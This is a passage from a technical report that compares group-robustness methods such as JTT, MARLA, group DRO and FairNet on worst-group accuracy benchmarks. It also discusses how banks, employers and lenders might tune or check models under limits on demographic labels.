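| MARLA, tuned with labels | No | No | Yes | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
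| JTT, tuned with labels | No | No | Yes | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 | 60.4 |
| XRM with group DRO | No | No | No | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 | – |
| MARLA | No | No | No | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Evidential Alignment | No | No | No | 78.9 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 74.5 |
| JTT | No | No | No | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 60.4 |
| Ordinary training | No | No | No | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 41.7 |

The rows for group DRO, ProME and XRM come from Wang and colleagues, who took their figures for older methods from earlier publications. The other rows come from Gourabathina and colleagues, who reran most methods but took JTT's tuned results on the first three benchmarks from the original JTT paper.

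MARLA barely depends on labels for choosing its settings. Using them for this raised its worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CivilComments and 2.2 on CelebA, and made no real difference on CheXpert. XRM without labels performs similarly to group DRO with all of them. A method therefore does not have to depend on labelled validation data as JTT does.

Caution is needed, though, because Gourabathina and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and Evidential Alignment did far worse than MARLA in that test on three of the four benchmarks. Differences in set-up also matter as much as differences between methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds instead of 91.4%. The paper's own method, which uses group labels in training, reached 91.2% on Waterbirds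 and 91.4% on CelebA.

The benchmarks are also unusually favourable to methods that use a model's errors to find groups. Most contain a strong shortcut that researchers already know about, and a model that relies on it makes errors concentrated in particular groups. Garg and colleagues' method sorts examples by whether the model gets them right, builds these divisions into the model and uses them as stand-in groups to decide when to stop. It put 73% of blond men in its "hard" branches, but only 47% of the minority group in a set of skin-lesion images. A loan model's errors about an ethnic group may be less concentrated than the errors in either of these datasets.

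The gains were smaller or less certain on the hospital records, which had no deliberately added shortcut. MARLA without labels improved worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2% on the intensive care records, but only from 93.3% to 94.2% on the heart patients' records, a difference within the variation between runs.

### How much a small labelled sample buys

A method that needs labels to choose its settings may not need many. Liu and colleagues shrank JTT's validation set on Waterbirds from about 1,200 photos to 119, and worst-group accuracy stayed at 86.9%. With about 60 photos it fell to 76.0%, still well above the 62.5% JTT reached with settings chosen by average accuracy. On CelebA, 993 labelled photos worked as well as nearly 20,000. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) also varied the share of labelled examples and found that every method it tested improved as the share grew.

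Such small samples suffice because worst-group accuracy differs so much between settings. A sample of 119 can distinguish a model with 87% worst-group accuracy from one with 62%, but not from one with 84%. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found in simulations that, with little data, choosing a model by the worst group's measured loss could produce a worse result for that group than choosing by overall loss. When there are many groups, the lowest accuracy may also be low by chance, so *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests averaging the three lowest.

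Labels can also be used in training. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) trains a detector to recognize members of a disadvantaged group and applies a correction only to the cases the detector flags. The paper tests this on CelebA with the usual task reversed, so the model predicts sex and blond hair is the sensitive attribute. Its figures are therefore not comparable with those above.

| Training photos with a group label | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
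|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 77.7% | 10.2 points |
| 163 | 81.9% | 7.3 points |
| 1,627 | 84.7% | 6.5 points |
| 16,269 | 85.5% | 6.4 points |
| 162,688 | 86.0% | 5.9 points |

Labelling 1% of the photos achieved 84% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that came from labelling all of them. But a version of FairNet with no labels, which treats statistical outliers as the disadvantaged group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.3%. Using 163 labels gave no improvement over that version, and using 1,627 labels raised worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points.

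It also matters which examples have labels. Wang and colleagues kept ProME's network fixed and retrained only its final layer. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% when they used labelled training photos and 92.5% when they used labelled validation photos. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 photos. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387, the difference was less than 2 points. A company with a limited budget for labels may therefore do better to label new cases than old training data.

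### Labels for one attribute but not another

A European bank can often use its customers' sex and age but not their ethnicity. If it chooses a model by the results for men and women, nothing in that choice protects an ethnic minority. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a related point about group DRO. In any set of groups, there is at least one that, if omitted, can end up with a worse model under group DRO than under ordinary training, unless ordinary training already does as well as possible for the remaining groups. The theorem does not show this for every group.

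Their experiments with partial labels gave mixed results. For the heart patients, they chose settings using age groups alone, then measured accuracy for combinations of age and sex. Compared with using no labels, this raised JTT's accuracy from 67.2% to 86.4%, lowered that of DRO on the worst fraction of losses from 88.7% to 47.5%, and changed MARLA's little. Labels for one attribute are therefore not a reliable substitute for labels for another, and a bank would need at least some ethnicity data to find out whether using other labels had helped.

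### A company that may test with labels but not train with them

A US employer can hold applicants' race and sex but takes a legal risk if it trains a hiring model with them. It could run Just Train Twice or MARLA and use the labels only to choose among the resulting models, since comparing finished models is easier to defend than training with labels. But tuning can involve dozens of comparisons, which makes this use of the labels harder to distinguish from training with them.

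Choosing a method that depends little on demographic labels is safer. The employer could tune MARLA by worst-class accuracy, then give a separate team two or three finished models to compare by race and sex. With this approach, MARLA would have lost at most about 2 points on the benchmarks, while JTT would have lost most of its benefit.

Deep feature reweighting and ProME use the labels to determine part of the finished model, so the employer should treat them as training with labels, even though their papers call the labelled data "validation" data. FairNet is even riskier because its detector estimates whether each new applicant belongs to the disadvantaged group and changes the model's calculation based on that estimate, which comes close to deciding by race or sex.

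With labels for testing, the employer can check a claim about worst-group accuracy directly, but it needs a larger sample than it needs for choosing settings. Suppose it has labelled 1,000 applicants with known job outcomes, 100 of them from a minority, and the model is right about 80% of that group. The standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points

so the measured accuracy could easily be 74% or 86%. The employer should also test on people whose labels played no part in the choice of model. The best score among many candidates is partly luck, and it will usually fall on new data.

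A car lender that collects answers through the self-test exception has a weaker case for using them to choose a model, because the exception clearly covers measurement but not product development. It would do better to finish the model without demographic labels and then check it with the self-test. In Europe, a result like MARLA's could be evidence against using ethnicity to tune a model under Article 4a.

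### A company that may hold no labels

Without a self-test, the car lender can run only the methods with "No" in all three label columns, plus DRO and adversarially reweighted learning if it tunes them without labels. It can check overall accuracy, accuracy among borrowers who repaid and among those who defaulted, and accuracy by age, which it is allowed to ask about. It can also confirm that a method changed the weights as intended, but it cannot check whether the worst-served racial group benefited.

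A lender could not tell from published results whether Just Train Twice (JTT) would work for its own customers. Without group labels, JTT scored 19 points higher than ordinary training on chest X-rays but 26 points lower on heart patients, and the lender would not know which of these cases its customers resembled.

Estimated labels are the lender's best remaining option. It could finish a model without labels and then use BISG to compare error rates by estimated race. *Fisher-Glass Learning* requires that a proxy be justified, which is hard here because the lender has no record of its own customers' race to check the estimates against. A European company would usually need the Article 4a exception even to use estimated labels, and with the exception it could often ask for the real labels instead.
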